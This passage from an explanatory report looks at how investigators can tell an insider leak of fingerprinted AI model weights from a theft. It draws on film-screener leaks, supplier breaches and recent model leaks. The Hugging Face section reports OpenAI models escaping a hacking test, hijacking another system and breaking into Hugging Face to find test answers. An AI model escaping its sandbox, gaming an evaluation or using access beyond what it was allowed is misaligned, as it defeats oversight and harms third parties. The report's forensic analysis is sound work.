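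Warner Bros. alleged in a lawsuit filed in the autumn of 2016 that the agency, not its client, had copied the films. According to Courthouse News's account of the allegations, instead of forwarding the discs directly, the agency used illegal software to remove their copy protection and put the films in a shared Google Drive folder. It then allegedly gave access to managers, relatives, friends and others outside the agency, including an assistant at another company who got access by handing over a screener that the agency didn't yet have.

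If this is right, the film leaked before the disc reached the person whose mark it carried. The watermark correctly identified the client's disc as the source of the leaked file, and the delivery record correctly showed where that disc was meant to go. An AI developer could have the same problem if it delivered weights through a reseller or a contractor who installs them. A record that listed only the final customer would name an organisation that might not have had the file when it leaked.

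The agency shut the folder down when Warner Bros. got in touch, and gave the studio a log listing more than 20 users who had downloaded the two films between 18 and 22 December. The log contained much more information than the FBI could have got from Kosove's DVD, but it didn't identify who had passed the films to the pirates. Even if one of those users did it, the average user on the list had less than a 5% chance of being the culprit.

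Warner Bros. could sue the agency without knowing which user had leaked the films. It alleged that the agency had broken the copy protection, copied the films and shared them, all of which would be unlawful whoever the leaker was. The agency apologized for the "improper sharing" but said that people in Hollywood commonly shared screeners and that Warner Bros. was well aware of it. The two sides later settled, according to MediaPost's *Warner Bros Settles With Talent Agency Over Leaked DVD Screeners*, so no court ruled on the allegations.

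The log the agency handed over also gave the studio evidence for its case against the agency. The agency said it was surprised to be sued after cooperating. Other companies that hold marked copies might see the lawsuit as a reason to hand over less.

### Leaks from suppliers

Leaks come from studios' outside suppliers as well as from award voters and their offices. Studios send these suppliers unfinished or unreleased work for sound, effects, subtitles and dubbing. McClellan and McClellan (2018) argue in *Held Hostage* that the suppliers attract thieves because their security is often weaker than the studio's. Three such leaks differed widely in what had happened inside the supplier.

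On 4 August 2017 an episode of *Game of Thrones* appeared online a few days before its broadcast. Hackers had recently broken into HBO, the American network that made the series, but the leaked episode had a watermark for Star India, which distributed the series in India. The watermark pointed to Star India's copy as the source of the leak.

But Star India had hired a contractor, Prime Focus Technologies, to manage the files. In Post Magazine's *Prime Focus Technologies responds to Game of Thrones leak* (2017), the contractor says that it searched its system logs, filed a complaint on 6 August and gave the police extensive evidence. The formal police report named one employee and one former employee. Scroll.in reports that officers then questioned staff through the night of 11 August and arrested four people. Fortune's *4 Arrested in India After 'Game of Thrones' Leak* (2017) confirms that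 three were employees of the contractor and the fourth was a former employee. The police charged them with criminal breach of trust and computer offences.

The investigation went from a company's name on the screen to four suspects in ten days. The watermark traced the copy only from HBO to Star India. What the police called an "electronic trail" then led from Star India to the contractor, according to The Quint's *Four Arrested for Allegedly Leaking Game Of Thrones S7E4* (2017). Investigators needed the contractor's internal logs and a night of questioning to identify particular people. The arrests don't prove guilt, and the contractor's account was self-interested, stressing that nobody had hacked its systems and that it held two security certifications. Still, the police and the contractor agreed that insiders were responsible.

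The second supplier, Larson Studios, was a sound company that worked on the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black*. In late 2016, a group calling itself The Dark Overlord broke into its computers. The Next Web (2017) reports that the hackers picked Larson at random after noticing a computer that ran Windows 7, an old operating system. They demanded a ransom, and Larson paid. According to Fortune (2017), the company contacted the FBI immediately but did not at first tell its clients, because the hackers had warned it not to. The hackers then demanded money from the clients too, and in spring 2017 they released ten unbroadcast episodes of the series.

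Nobody needed a watermark to explain this leak, because the thieves identified themselves. If they hadn't, a watermark identifying Larson's copy would have led Netflix to a company that had known about a theft for months and said nothing. Netflix might well have taken that silence as a sign of guilt, although Larson had kept quiet because the thieves had threatened it.

Graham Cluley's *Movie studio tells all about Dark Overlord's leak* reports that Larson still lost some clients after the break-in and spent a six-figure sum on better security. Other clients began asking the company about leaks of films it had never worked on.

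The cause of the leak at the third supplier, the dubbing and subtitling company Iyuno, is still in dispute. In August 2024, more than a dozen unreleased series and films, including the second season of *Arcane*, appeared online within a few days. Moore (2024), in *Netflix "Aggressively Taking Action" Against Leaks As Source Is Revealed*, reports that someone had removed the identifying marks from some of the files, but others still showed they came from Iyuno. The company confirmed "unauthorized access to confidential content" and said it was trying to identify those responsible.

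Accounts differ on how the files got out. The security firm MomentPort, which had a client among the victims, concluded that outsiders had got into the web application where Iyuno stored its files. The firm also relayed an anonymous claim that anyone with an email address could register for an account. But according to GosuGamers, a user who took credit for the leak said the access came through a friend who worked at Iyuno.

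MomentPort noticed that all the files had the same small picture size and the same encoding, which suggests that they came from one server. This helps to locate the server, but it doesn't show whether an outsider with a new account or an employee with an old one downloaded the files, since either could have done so. Iyuno's records of who registered and logged in would be more useful. Netflix also tried to trace the leak through a user of Discord, a chat service. Gizmodo reports that a California court issued a subpoena ordering Discord to disclose information that could identify the user.

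In April 2026 an anonymous user posted clips from *The Legend of Aang*, an unreleased Paramount film, and said that someone at Nickelodeon, a Paramount subsidiary, had accidentally emailed him the whole film. His story deserves some suspicion, because people who post leaks may lie or joke about where they got them. NickALive! (2026) reports that an initial investigation found no connection with Paramount's systems, and that the user had got his full copy from a friend.

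### Who counts as an insider?

These are single cases, and a developer might reasonably want to know what share of all leaked copies are leaked by insiders. The well-known figure for films measures something different.

For *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), Byers, Cranor and colleagues searched a website that indexed pirated films for 312 titles that had been in the American box-office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003. They downloaded a small part of every copy they could find, which gave them 285 playable samples covering 183 of the films. People watched the samples and noted the picture quality, the sound and any visible marks. The study attributed 220 of the samples, or 77%, to industry insiders.

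Byers and colleagues did not know who had leaked any of these copies. They inferred it, counting a copy as an insider leak if it met any one of these conditions:

- It appeared before the film reached cinemas.
- It was visibly unfinished, with a microphone often hanging into the shot, for example.
- It had industry text or a visible watermark on the picture.
- Somebody had filmed it from a cinema screen but apparently recorded the sound directly from the projector, and it appeared before the DVD or video release.
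- It plainly came from a DVD or video that was not yet on sale.

Only 35 samples had a visible watermark or text, and a handful were unfinished. Most of the 220 must therefore have been classified by the date and quality of the copy. A typical "insider" leak in the study was a clean DVD copy that appeared before the DVD went on sale.

That is a sensible way to rule out ordinary customers, but Byers and colleagues point out that it probably misses some insider leaks, because pirates could cut marks out and the website often listed copies late. They also acknowledge that it may have counted a few customers as insiders, because some shops sold DVDs early.

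The larger difficulty is that Byers and colleagues define "insider" broadly, as anyone who takes part in making or distributing a film, other than the final consumer. That includes critics and award voters, but also projectionists, workers at DVD factories and shop assistants. Many of these people never received a copy in their own name. C's insiders are only the people with permission to use C's copy. A finding that 77% of pirated copies came from somewhere in the film industry therefore doesn't mean that 77% came from the recipient named on a watermark or that recipient's staff.

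The rules can't distinguish an insider from a burglar either, because they depend on what a copy looks like and when it appeared. If hackers stole a finished film from a sound company and released it before it reached cinemas, the study would count it as an insider leak. By the same logic, the theft from Larson Studios would have gone into the 77%. It would be a serious mistake to use that figure as the starting probability that an employee, rather than an intruder, leaked C's weights.

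The study's own example shows how long the chain from a recipient to the internet can be. In June 2003 an unfinished version of *The Hulk* appeared online two weeks before the film's release. An employee of a Manhattan advertising firm had given a tape to a friend, who gave it to Kerry Gonzalez, who posted it. Gonzalez had blacked out the security tags in the corner of the picture, but the studio reportedly identified the source from what was left of them. The FBI separately found Gonzalez through his internet provider, and he pleaded guilty. The tags led to the start of the chain and the provider's records led to the end, but neither would have been enough to show how the film got from one to the other.

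### Discs and servers

A screener usually passes through more hands than a file of weights needs to. A courier carries it, an assistant signs for it, and the recipient may lend it to a relative to watch. C's doctors can use a model on the hospital's server while only a few administrators have access to the file. If C has set things up this way, it has fewer insiders who could be the source of a leak than a film company with a disc in the post room.

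Discs and tapes also leave fewer logs than computers do. Kosove could offer only his word, and the FBI learned about Sprague because Caridi talked. In the Innovative Artists and *Game of Thrones* cases, the films were on computers that logged users' activity, and investigators got lists of users or suspects. Model weights are on such computers from the start, so a licensee should often be able to offer more than a denial if it kept the logs and nobody tampered with them.

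Model weights are much easier to steal remotely than tapes, though. A thief would have had to go to Caridi's house or intercept a parcel to get his tapes. Hackers robbed Larson over the internet, after choosing the company more or less at random. An intruder is therefore a more plausible explanation for a leaked model than for a leaked tape, and the supplier cases are a better comparison for C than the Oscar voters are.

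A model's licensee is also usually an organization, whereas the studios sent each tape to one person. Davis could telephone the man who knew what had happened to the tape, but a developer that telephones C will probably reach a manager who has to find out.

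## How have AI models escaped through customers and suppliers?

The AI leak most like C's happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024. VentureBeat reports that on about 28 January a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it on the message board 4chan. The model did surprisingly well on tests and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some people guessed that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models with little announcement. Others suspected an employee or a customer.

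Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He described the leaked version as "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

If C were that customer, this would be an insider leak. But Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, or say how Mistral had found them.

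The watermark may not have helped identify the customer, because Mensch's statement doesn't make clear whether Mistral had put the same mark in every copy or a different one in each customer's. If every copy had the same mark, Mistral must have found the customer some other way. Perhaps only one customer had a quantised version, or perhaps the customer admitted the leak.

Mistral would also have needed something besides the mark to know that an employee was to blame, such as a confession, the customer's logs or the details behind the Miqu Dev account. The public has only Mensch's word that it was an employee, and he may have been relying on what the customer told Mistral. A customer whose managers had approved the release would have had a reason to blame an employee, though there is no sign that this happened.

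The model's name does little to identify who posted it. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "Miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". If it was, the poster knew what the file was, but so would any manager, employee or thief who found it in a folder with Mistral's name on it.

Mistral does not seem to have been very upset. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* says the company appeared to have no plans to have the model removed. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" and had made good progress since. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder mentions any penalty for the customer or its employee. Miqu is therefore good evidence that a marked copy can leak through a customer's employee, but a poor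 guide to cases where the developer is angry and the customer denies responsibility.

Meta had a similar leak a year earlier. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to researchers whom it approved case by case. About a week later an anonymous user posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Mensch said that Mistral had trained its model to start working with "a few selected customers", so Mistral had a short list of possible sources even without a mark. Meta's list was much longer, and if all the researchers received identical files, Meta could not have used the leaked copy to narrow it down.

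A different fingerprint in each copy would have let Meta trace the leak to one application, but somebody could have applied in another person's name, so even a correct match could have given Meta the wrong name. This is less of a worry with C, because it is hard to impersonate a group of hospitals that has signed a contract and paid for a model.

### Access without the weights

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company initially limited it to about 40 organisations. A handful of people in a private Discord group were using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report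 of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

These people gained access to a model, but the reports don't mention anyone taking its weights. The word "leaked" in the headline obscures this difference, which matters because Anthropic or its supplier could still cut off the group's access. They couldn't have done that if the group had copied the weights.

A fingerprint in the weights would not have helped here because there was no leaked file to read it from. The developer's usage records serve a similar purpose, since they show which supplier's or customer's account sent each request. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the access reportedly came through a supplier's environment and that Anthropic's own infrastructure was not directly compromised. An investigator who knew the supplier's name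 would still have had to find the contractor, and then the rest of the group.

The case is also hard to classify as either an insider leak or a breach, because the contractor had permission to be on the supplier's systems and the others apparently did not. An investigator using Bayes' rule needs explanations that don't overlap, and so has to decide in advance how to classify such a case. One reasonable rule is to call it an insider leak if the contractor knowingly let the others in, and a breach if they used the contractor's access without the contractor knowing. Bloomberg's account, in which the contractor belonged to the group, suggests an insider leak.

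A second supplier was involved, though it did not have the model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group used information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A developer investigating the incident could easily miss Mercor, because it would not appear in a record of who had received Mythos.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The arithmetic supports him. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is

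$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 95%. If only five administrators at C can reach the weights file, the chance is about 0.5%. So the number of people with access should greatly affect how likely an insider leak looks before anyone has seen the logs, and a developer can ask C for that number on the first day.

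Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China had already done so. That may be a sensible assumption for someone planning a company's defences, but he offered no evidence for it. An investigator can infer from the group's success that others could have got in, but not who did.

### A supplier's supplier

Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It had two breaches in October 2026, and in the first the intruder reached some model weights.

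Fireworks AI found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It said in its first public notice that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, but corrected this in an update on 9 November. The breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

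"Incomplete" could mean that the intruder got only some of the files, or that the customers had not finished training the models. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, uses a word that means "unfinished". The difference would matter for tracing a stolen copy by its fingerprint. If the fingerprint sits in one part of the file, a thief who took only other parts would have nothing that identifies the recipient. An unfinished model might not have a fingerprint yet, or it might contain the fingerprint of the finished model the customer started from.

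These weights probably had no mark identifying a recipient, because Fireworks mostly runs open models that anyone can download. Its customers adapt those models to their own needs. There are no reports that the weights have appeared online, and they won't necessarily appear. Fireworks linked the first breach to a group that sells stolen access to language models, and such a group can make money without publishing weights.

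The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used the provider to reach those machines, affecting more customer data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the hackers reached billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". The weights that Fireworks described were involved in the first breach. Claims Journal notes that Fireworks did not say who was behind the second.

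Suppose C pays a hosting company like Fireworks to run its fingerprinted copy, and the hosting company rents its machines from a cloud provider. If an intruder gets in through the cloud provider and publishes the weights, the fingerprint leads to C. C's own logs show no intrusion, because nobody broke into C. The hosting company's logs may show the intrusion, or they may show only where it entered from. In the second case, the useful records belong to the cloud provider, which C has no contract with and may never have heard of.

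The two notices came a month apart. 杨 dates the first to 9 October, three days after Fireworks found the problem. A licensee that asked about its model on 10 October would have heard that there was no evidence of access to customers' models. The licensee could have passed this answer on to the developer in good faith, but for a few customers it would have turned out to be wrong.

The strength of such an answer as evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose that three days' work would uncover a theft of weights half the time and would never produce a false report. Finding nothing is then half as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't, so it only halves the odds of a theft. If a month's work would uncover a theft nine times in ten, finding nothing would divide the odds by ten. A developer should therefore ask C's supplier how far its search has got as well as what it has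 found. If C's answer changes in November, that is only weak evidence that C was lying in October.

Some of Fireworks' customers found out late. Greig reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, heard about the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have reached customer data. On 7 October, somebody used valid credentials belonging to an Uber supplier to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for that supplier. David reports that Uber's alerts never fired. Uber acted two days later, when the supplier told it what had happened.

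An entry made with the supplier's credentials was about as likely to appear during normal work as during a theft, so it gave Uber no reason to investigate. Like the employee's name in C's log, it also didn't prove who was at the keyboard. Fireworks has not said how the intruder first got its internal credentials, so it is still unclear whether anyone there was careless or dishonest.

Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor all traced their problems to Fireworks. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. A common cause is likely, since the three customers had the same supplier and their problems occurred within the same few weeks. But Fireworks had two breaches that month, and the criminals may have sold what they took.

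### Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI

In the strangest of the 2026 incidents, the organisation responsible did not know that it was responsible. Hugging Face, the website where Miqu had appeared, announced in July that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder was an AI system acting on its own, and it took several weeks to establish whose it was and whose equipment it had used:

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | Who was behind the intrusion |
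|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system, running on an unknown model for an unknown party |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's own models, during an internal test |
| 29 July | Modal | OpenAI's models, which had also used a Modal customer's system |
| 30 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models. An unknown third party had set up the system on Modal, and the makers of the test had no part in it. |
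| 26 August | OpenAI | Mainly one internal research model, taking actions that no human directed |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. It reported the attack to law enforcement, and the FBI already had the case by the time OpenAI got in touch (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). At that stage, it would have been natural to suspect a criminal gang or a foreign government.

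OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, then announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills on exercises called ExploitGym, and the models had escaped the test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an alert on 19 July started the investigation and staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had cut off the intruder's access a week earlier.

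If Hugging Face had telephoned OpenAI in the middle of that week and asked whether it was involved, OpenAI's managers could have sincerely said no. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what this meant. A sincere denial from C's managers is therefore evidence that they did not authorise what happened at C, but it is much weaker evidence about what C's employees or automated systems were doing.

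Hugging Face had excellent records. By analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, it worked out when the intruder arrived and which credentials it had touched, but it could not identify OpenAI. Identifying it required OpenAI's own logs and OpenAI's decision to come forward. A criminal gang would have had the same kind of evidence on its machines but would have kept quiet about it.

The Hugging Face case is fairly encouraging for an honest licensee. Several days before anyone knew who the intruder was, the company could show that an outsider had broken in. If C's copy leaks after a break-in, C may likewise be able to prove the break-in without naming the thief. It is harder for a developer to show that there was no break-in, because the developer has to rely on C's records being complete.

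The trail of an attack can lead to the wrong people, as it could have with Modal, a cloud company in New York. OpenAI's models had taken over a system that a Modal customer was running on the company's platform, and used it as a base. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the customer had left the system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. An investigator tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would have reached Modal first and then its customer, although neither had carried it out.

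The customer's system also had a misleading name. Axios reported that it was associated with CyberGym, an earlier set of exercises by the University of California, Berkeley researchers who made ExploitGym, so an investigator could easily have suspected them. But Jingxuan He, one of the people behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg that he didn't know who had set the system up, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers also use CyberGym, so the name indicated the system's purpose without identifying its owner. Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the correction said that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had put the CyberGym label on the system.

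The models also used four accounts on four outside services, with login details that somebody had left exposed. OpenAI says the models used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only looked around in the other two. The owners of the first two could have found their names in the records of an attack they knew nothing about, like Karen in Lin's example.

In Lin's terms, the machines included a system rented from Modal and the responsible party was OpenAI, but nobody was at the keyboard. OpenAI's staff had chosen the test and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the models carried out the break-in themselves. The four histories for C's copy all assume that a person took the file or lost it. A fifth is now possible, in which another company's AI system takes the copy during a task unrelated to C. For C this would still be a breach, and its logs might look much the same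 as after a human break-in. But an investigator who looked for someone with a motive to steal from C could go wrong, because the responsible company might not have one, just as OpenAI had no quarrel with Hugging Face.

The published accounts of the July incident mention datasets and credentials but no stolen model weights. One detail is still close to C's situation. OpenAI says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. If the data's owner had received it under licence, with a fingerprint in it, a trace would have led to the owner, whose only part in the leak was storing the data with Hugging Face.

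## What evidence separates a theft from an inside leak?

Suppose C accepts the match but says hackers must have stolen the model, while the developer suspects one of C's employees. Most of the evidence that could settle this is on C's own computers, and a careful leaker could have faked some of it.

### How common are break-ins and inside leaks?

The investigator needs starting odds, and a tempting source is the yearly survey by the American telecoms company Verizon. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors such as police forces, insurers and forensics firms:

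| | All industries | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider was responsible | 88% | 81% |
| An insider was responsible | 12% | 19% |
| A supplier or other third party was involved | 48% | 32% |

For a group of hospitals like C, these figures suggest odds of about four to one that an outsider was responsible, but they are weak evidence in a case of stolen weights.

Verizon counts people who made honest mistakes, such as setting up a server wrongly, as insiders. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for 3% of breaches across all industries, so leaving out the mistakes would make an outsider even more likely.

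The way Verizon gathers its cases also tilts its figures toward outside attackers. It now collects more data in bulk from big extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches. A gang has to make itself known to demand a ransom, but an employee who copies a file to a personal account does not, and Verizon calls insider thefts of proprietary data "frequently the hardest to catch". The insiders' share of breaches fell from 18% to 12% in a year, perhaps partly because Verizon counted more gang attacks.

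Most of these breaches are also a different kind of crime. Money was a motive in 99% of the healthcare cases, but someone who posts a model for anyone to download, as Miqu Dev did, doesn't earn anything directly. The film study that attributed 77% of pirated copies to insiders has the opposite bias, because it counted everyone in the film industry as an insider. Two investigators could read the same logs and blame different people if one started from 77% and the other from 19%.

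Verizon's 48% supplier figure includes breaches in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, stole the data from a supplier's systems, or used a supplier's connection to get into the victim's network. Only a theft from the supplier's own systems resembles what happened at Fireworks. The 48% also overlaps with the other figures, because when a hacker goes through a supplier, Verizon attributes the breach to the hacker, not the supplier.

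Facts about C would make a better starting point, especially how many people could access the weights and how exposed the server was. The investigator can also repeat the calculation from several starting points. If the most likely culprit changes, the evidence isn't yet strong enough to accuse anyone.

### Who opened the file?

C's server may record every account that reads the weights file, along with the time and the machine. An entry under an administrator's name points to an insider, but less strongly because intruders often use stolen passwords. Verizon found that attackers had abused login details at some stage in 39% of breaches, excluding those caused by errors or misuse. Replacing the invented 0.3 in the earlier calculation with 0.39 would lower the probability of an insider leak from 62% to 56%.

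To tell whether a password was used by its owner or a thief, the investigator can look at what happened around the time of the login. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the security firm's 2025 investigations, found that 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing, in which an attacker phones staff and talks them into giving access. Some attackers ask the help desk to reset the second login step, such as a code on a phone. If C's help desk reset this step for an administrator the day before the copying, and the administrator denies having called, an intruder becomes much more likely. A recording of the call would be stronger evidence, since the administrator could be lying.

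An intruder may also have to hunt for the weights, while an administrator knows where they are, so a search through dozens of folders just before the copying is some evidence of an intruder. But insiders sometimes have to look around too. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), they allege that he had used a productivity tool to make repeated inquiries about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. If the allegations are true, an insider did the kind of research an investigator might expect from a stranger.

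If the file log has no suspicious entry, somebody may have taken the weights by another route. Many companies run several virtual machines on one physical computer, and Mandiant reports that intruders have copied the virtual disks from the layer underneath without logging in to the virtual machines. A thief who took C's weights this way would leave nothing in the server's own file log.

### Transfers and sign-ins

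Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under two minutes. The transfer should stand out in C's traffic records if C normally sends out little data. Its destination may be more useful than its size for telling a theft from a leak. A transfer to an employee's personal storage account suggests an insider, while one to a server that criminals have used against other companies suggests an intruder.

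A thief could send out less than half a gigabyte a night for a month, which might be hard to notice in a hospital that sends scans to other hospitals all day. If the traffic records are complete and show no transfer, the file may have left on a drive. That favours an insider or a lost parcel over a remote intruder.

An insider can also disguise the files they take. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential documents about the company's AI computers. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* reports that he copied the material into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to his personal account. A search for the original files leaving Google's network could have missed the PDFs. Changing the format works less well for hiding model weights, because 14 gigabytes of weights stay roughly the same size after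 conversion.

A sign-in from a foreign country at three in the morning could come from an intruder, or from an employee who is on holiday or using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. Nickolas Sharp, who had administrative access at an American technology company, used a VPN while he downloaded gigabytes of its confidential data in December 2020. The Justice Department says that a brief failure of his home internet connection during the theft exposed his real IP address. Without that failure, the connection records would have given investigators much less reason to suspect an employee.

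Sign-ins and transfers can overlap as evidence. Suppose a sign-in from abroad is four times as likely with an intruder as with an insider, and so is a transfer to a foreign server. If the two were independent, the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16. But if whoever signed in sent the file back to the same address, the transfer adds hardly any evidence and the combined ratio is still about 4.

### Malware and badges

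Malware is evidence of a breach if it could have copied the weights and was running when they were taken. Finding no malware is weaker evidence of an inside leak, because intruders may not have used any or may have hidden it. Mandiant found that some of the intruders who stay longest prefer legitimate passwords to custom malware. Others put their malware on network equipment that ordinary security software can't inspect.

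Physical access records matter most when somebody could have plugged in a drive. If C's server room has a locked door and only two employees' badges opened it that week, those two are obvious people to question. But someone else may have used their badges. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that, according to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google discovered this from surveillance footage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

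A badge thus has the same weakness as a password, since someone other than its owner can use it. Badge records can wrongly place an innocent employee in the server room or give a guilty one an alibi. Camera footage is harder to fake but may not show much. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the OpenAI case, prosecutors say cameras recorded the engineer near the conference room on several dates. That is weak evidence, since many employees walk past a conference room. The more damaging allegation is that he left a bag in another room, and that security staff found his wallet and a similar recorder inside it.

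### What can the leaked file show?

The leaked file is the one important piece of evidence that C doesn't control. The developer can download it, keep it and compare it with the copy it delivered. Apart from the fingerprint, several features may show when the file left C and from which machine:

| Feature | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version | If C received an update in May and the leaked file is the older version, it came from a machine or backup that still held the older one. | A thief may have taken the file months before posting it. |
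| Precision | A file at full precision can't have come from a laptop that held only a quantised copy. | A quantised file could have come from either, because anyone can quantise a model after taking it. |
| Date | The day the file appeared online is the latest day on which it could have left C. | Anyone can change the date that a computer stores with a file. |
| Later training | If C retrained the model on its own letters in April and the leaked copy includes that training, it left C after April. | The person who took the file may have trained it further, which can hide what C had done. |

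These clues usually narrow down which machine the model was taken from or when, and only indirectly who took it. If the leaked version existed only on one engineer's laptop, the suspects are the engineer and anyone who could get into that laptop, including an intruder. But investigators can then examine one laptop thoroughly instead of a whole hospital network.

The file can also rule out a particular theft. Suppose C shows that an intruder broke in on 3 March and that its staff removed the intruder a week later. If the leaked copy includes the April training, that intruder can't have taken it unless they kept another way in.

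### What is a clean search worth?

C may report that it searched its systems and found no sign of a break-in. As with Fireworks' first search, the value of that answer depends on the probability $d$ that the search would find traces of a real breach. If the examiners never mistake something harmless for an attack, finding nothing is $1-d$ times as likely with a breach as without one, so

$$\text{odds of a breach after}=\text{odds before}\times(1-d).$$

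If $d=0.6$, even odds of a breach fall to 0.4 to 1, and its probability falls from 50% to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. Nearly three in ten such leaks would therefore still be thefts. The odds would fall to zero only if the search could never miss a breach.

The value of $d$ depends heavily on how far back the logs go. Many organisations keep them for 90 days. Suppose someone copied C's weights on 1 March, the file appeared online on 1 June, and the developer phoned C on 15 June. C's logs would reach back only to 17 March, so the record of the copying would already be gone.

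Intruders add to the delay by staying hidden. Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it. The median in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before but still well within the period a 90-day log covers. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Koreans who take remote technology jobs and are in effect hostile employees. Intrusions with a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. By day 393, a 90-day log no longer covers the first 303 days. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves an organisation "completely blind" to how such an intruder got in.

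Even these figures are probably too low for intrusions in general, because Mandiant can't measure intrusions that nobody has detected. They also cover only the time until detection, while the relevant delay for a leaked model runs from the copying to the start of the search. A thief can leave the network after a day and keep the file for a year before posting it.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a search has a 0.6 chance of finding a breach if the logs cover the theft, and a 0.1 chance if they don't, because some malware or a changed setting may have survived. Starting from even odds, and with invented numbers throughout, a clean search gives:

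| Do C's logs reach back to the theft? | $d$ | Probability of a breach after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.6 | 29% |
| Perhaps (a 50% chance) | 0.35 | 39% |
| No | 0.1 | 47% |

With the logs gone, a search that finds no breach is very weak evidence that none happened. A developer that hears "we found no evidence of a breach" should ask which machines C searched and how many days of logs it had. C's staff may also have missed a breach before the developer called. The organisation first found the problem itself in only 52% of Mandiant's cases. In the rest, an outside party or the attackers told it.

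Examiners can estimate $d$ by copying a harmless file of the same size from C's server, using a test account, and checking whether the logs record it. If the logs don't record it, the absence of such a record from March means very little. The test assumes that C's logging hasn't changed since March.

### False claims of theft

A licensee under suspicion has an obvious reason to blame an intruder, as defendants in computer crime cases have done. The best-known is Aaron Caffrey, a British teenager. In September 2001 an attack from his computer overloaded the web server of the Port of Houston in Texas. At his trial in 2003 both sides agreed that the attack had come from his computer, much as C and the developer agree that the leaked copy is C's. Caffrey said other hackers had taken control of the computer with a Trojan, a malicious program that poses as something useful.

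*The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2004) recounts that examiners found attack tools on Caffrey's computer but no trace of a Trojan. The defence answered that the Trojan could have wiped itself. The prosecution's expert said no such program existed, but the jury acquitted Caffrey within a few hours.

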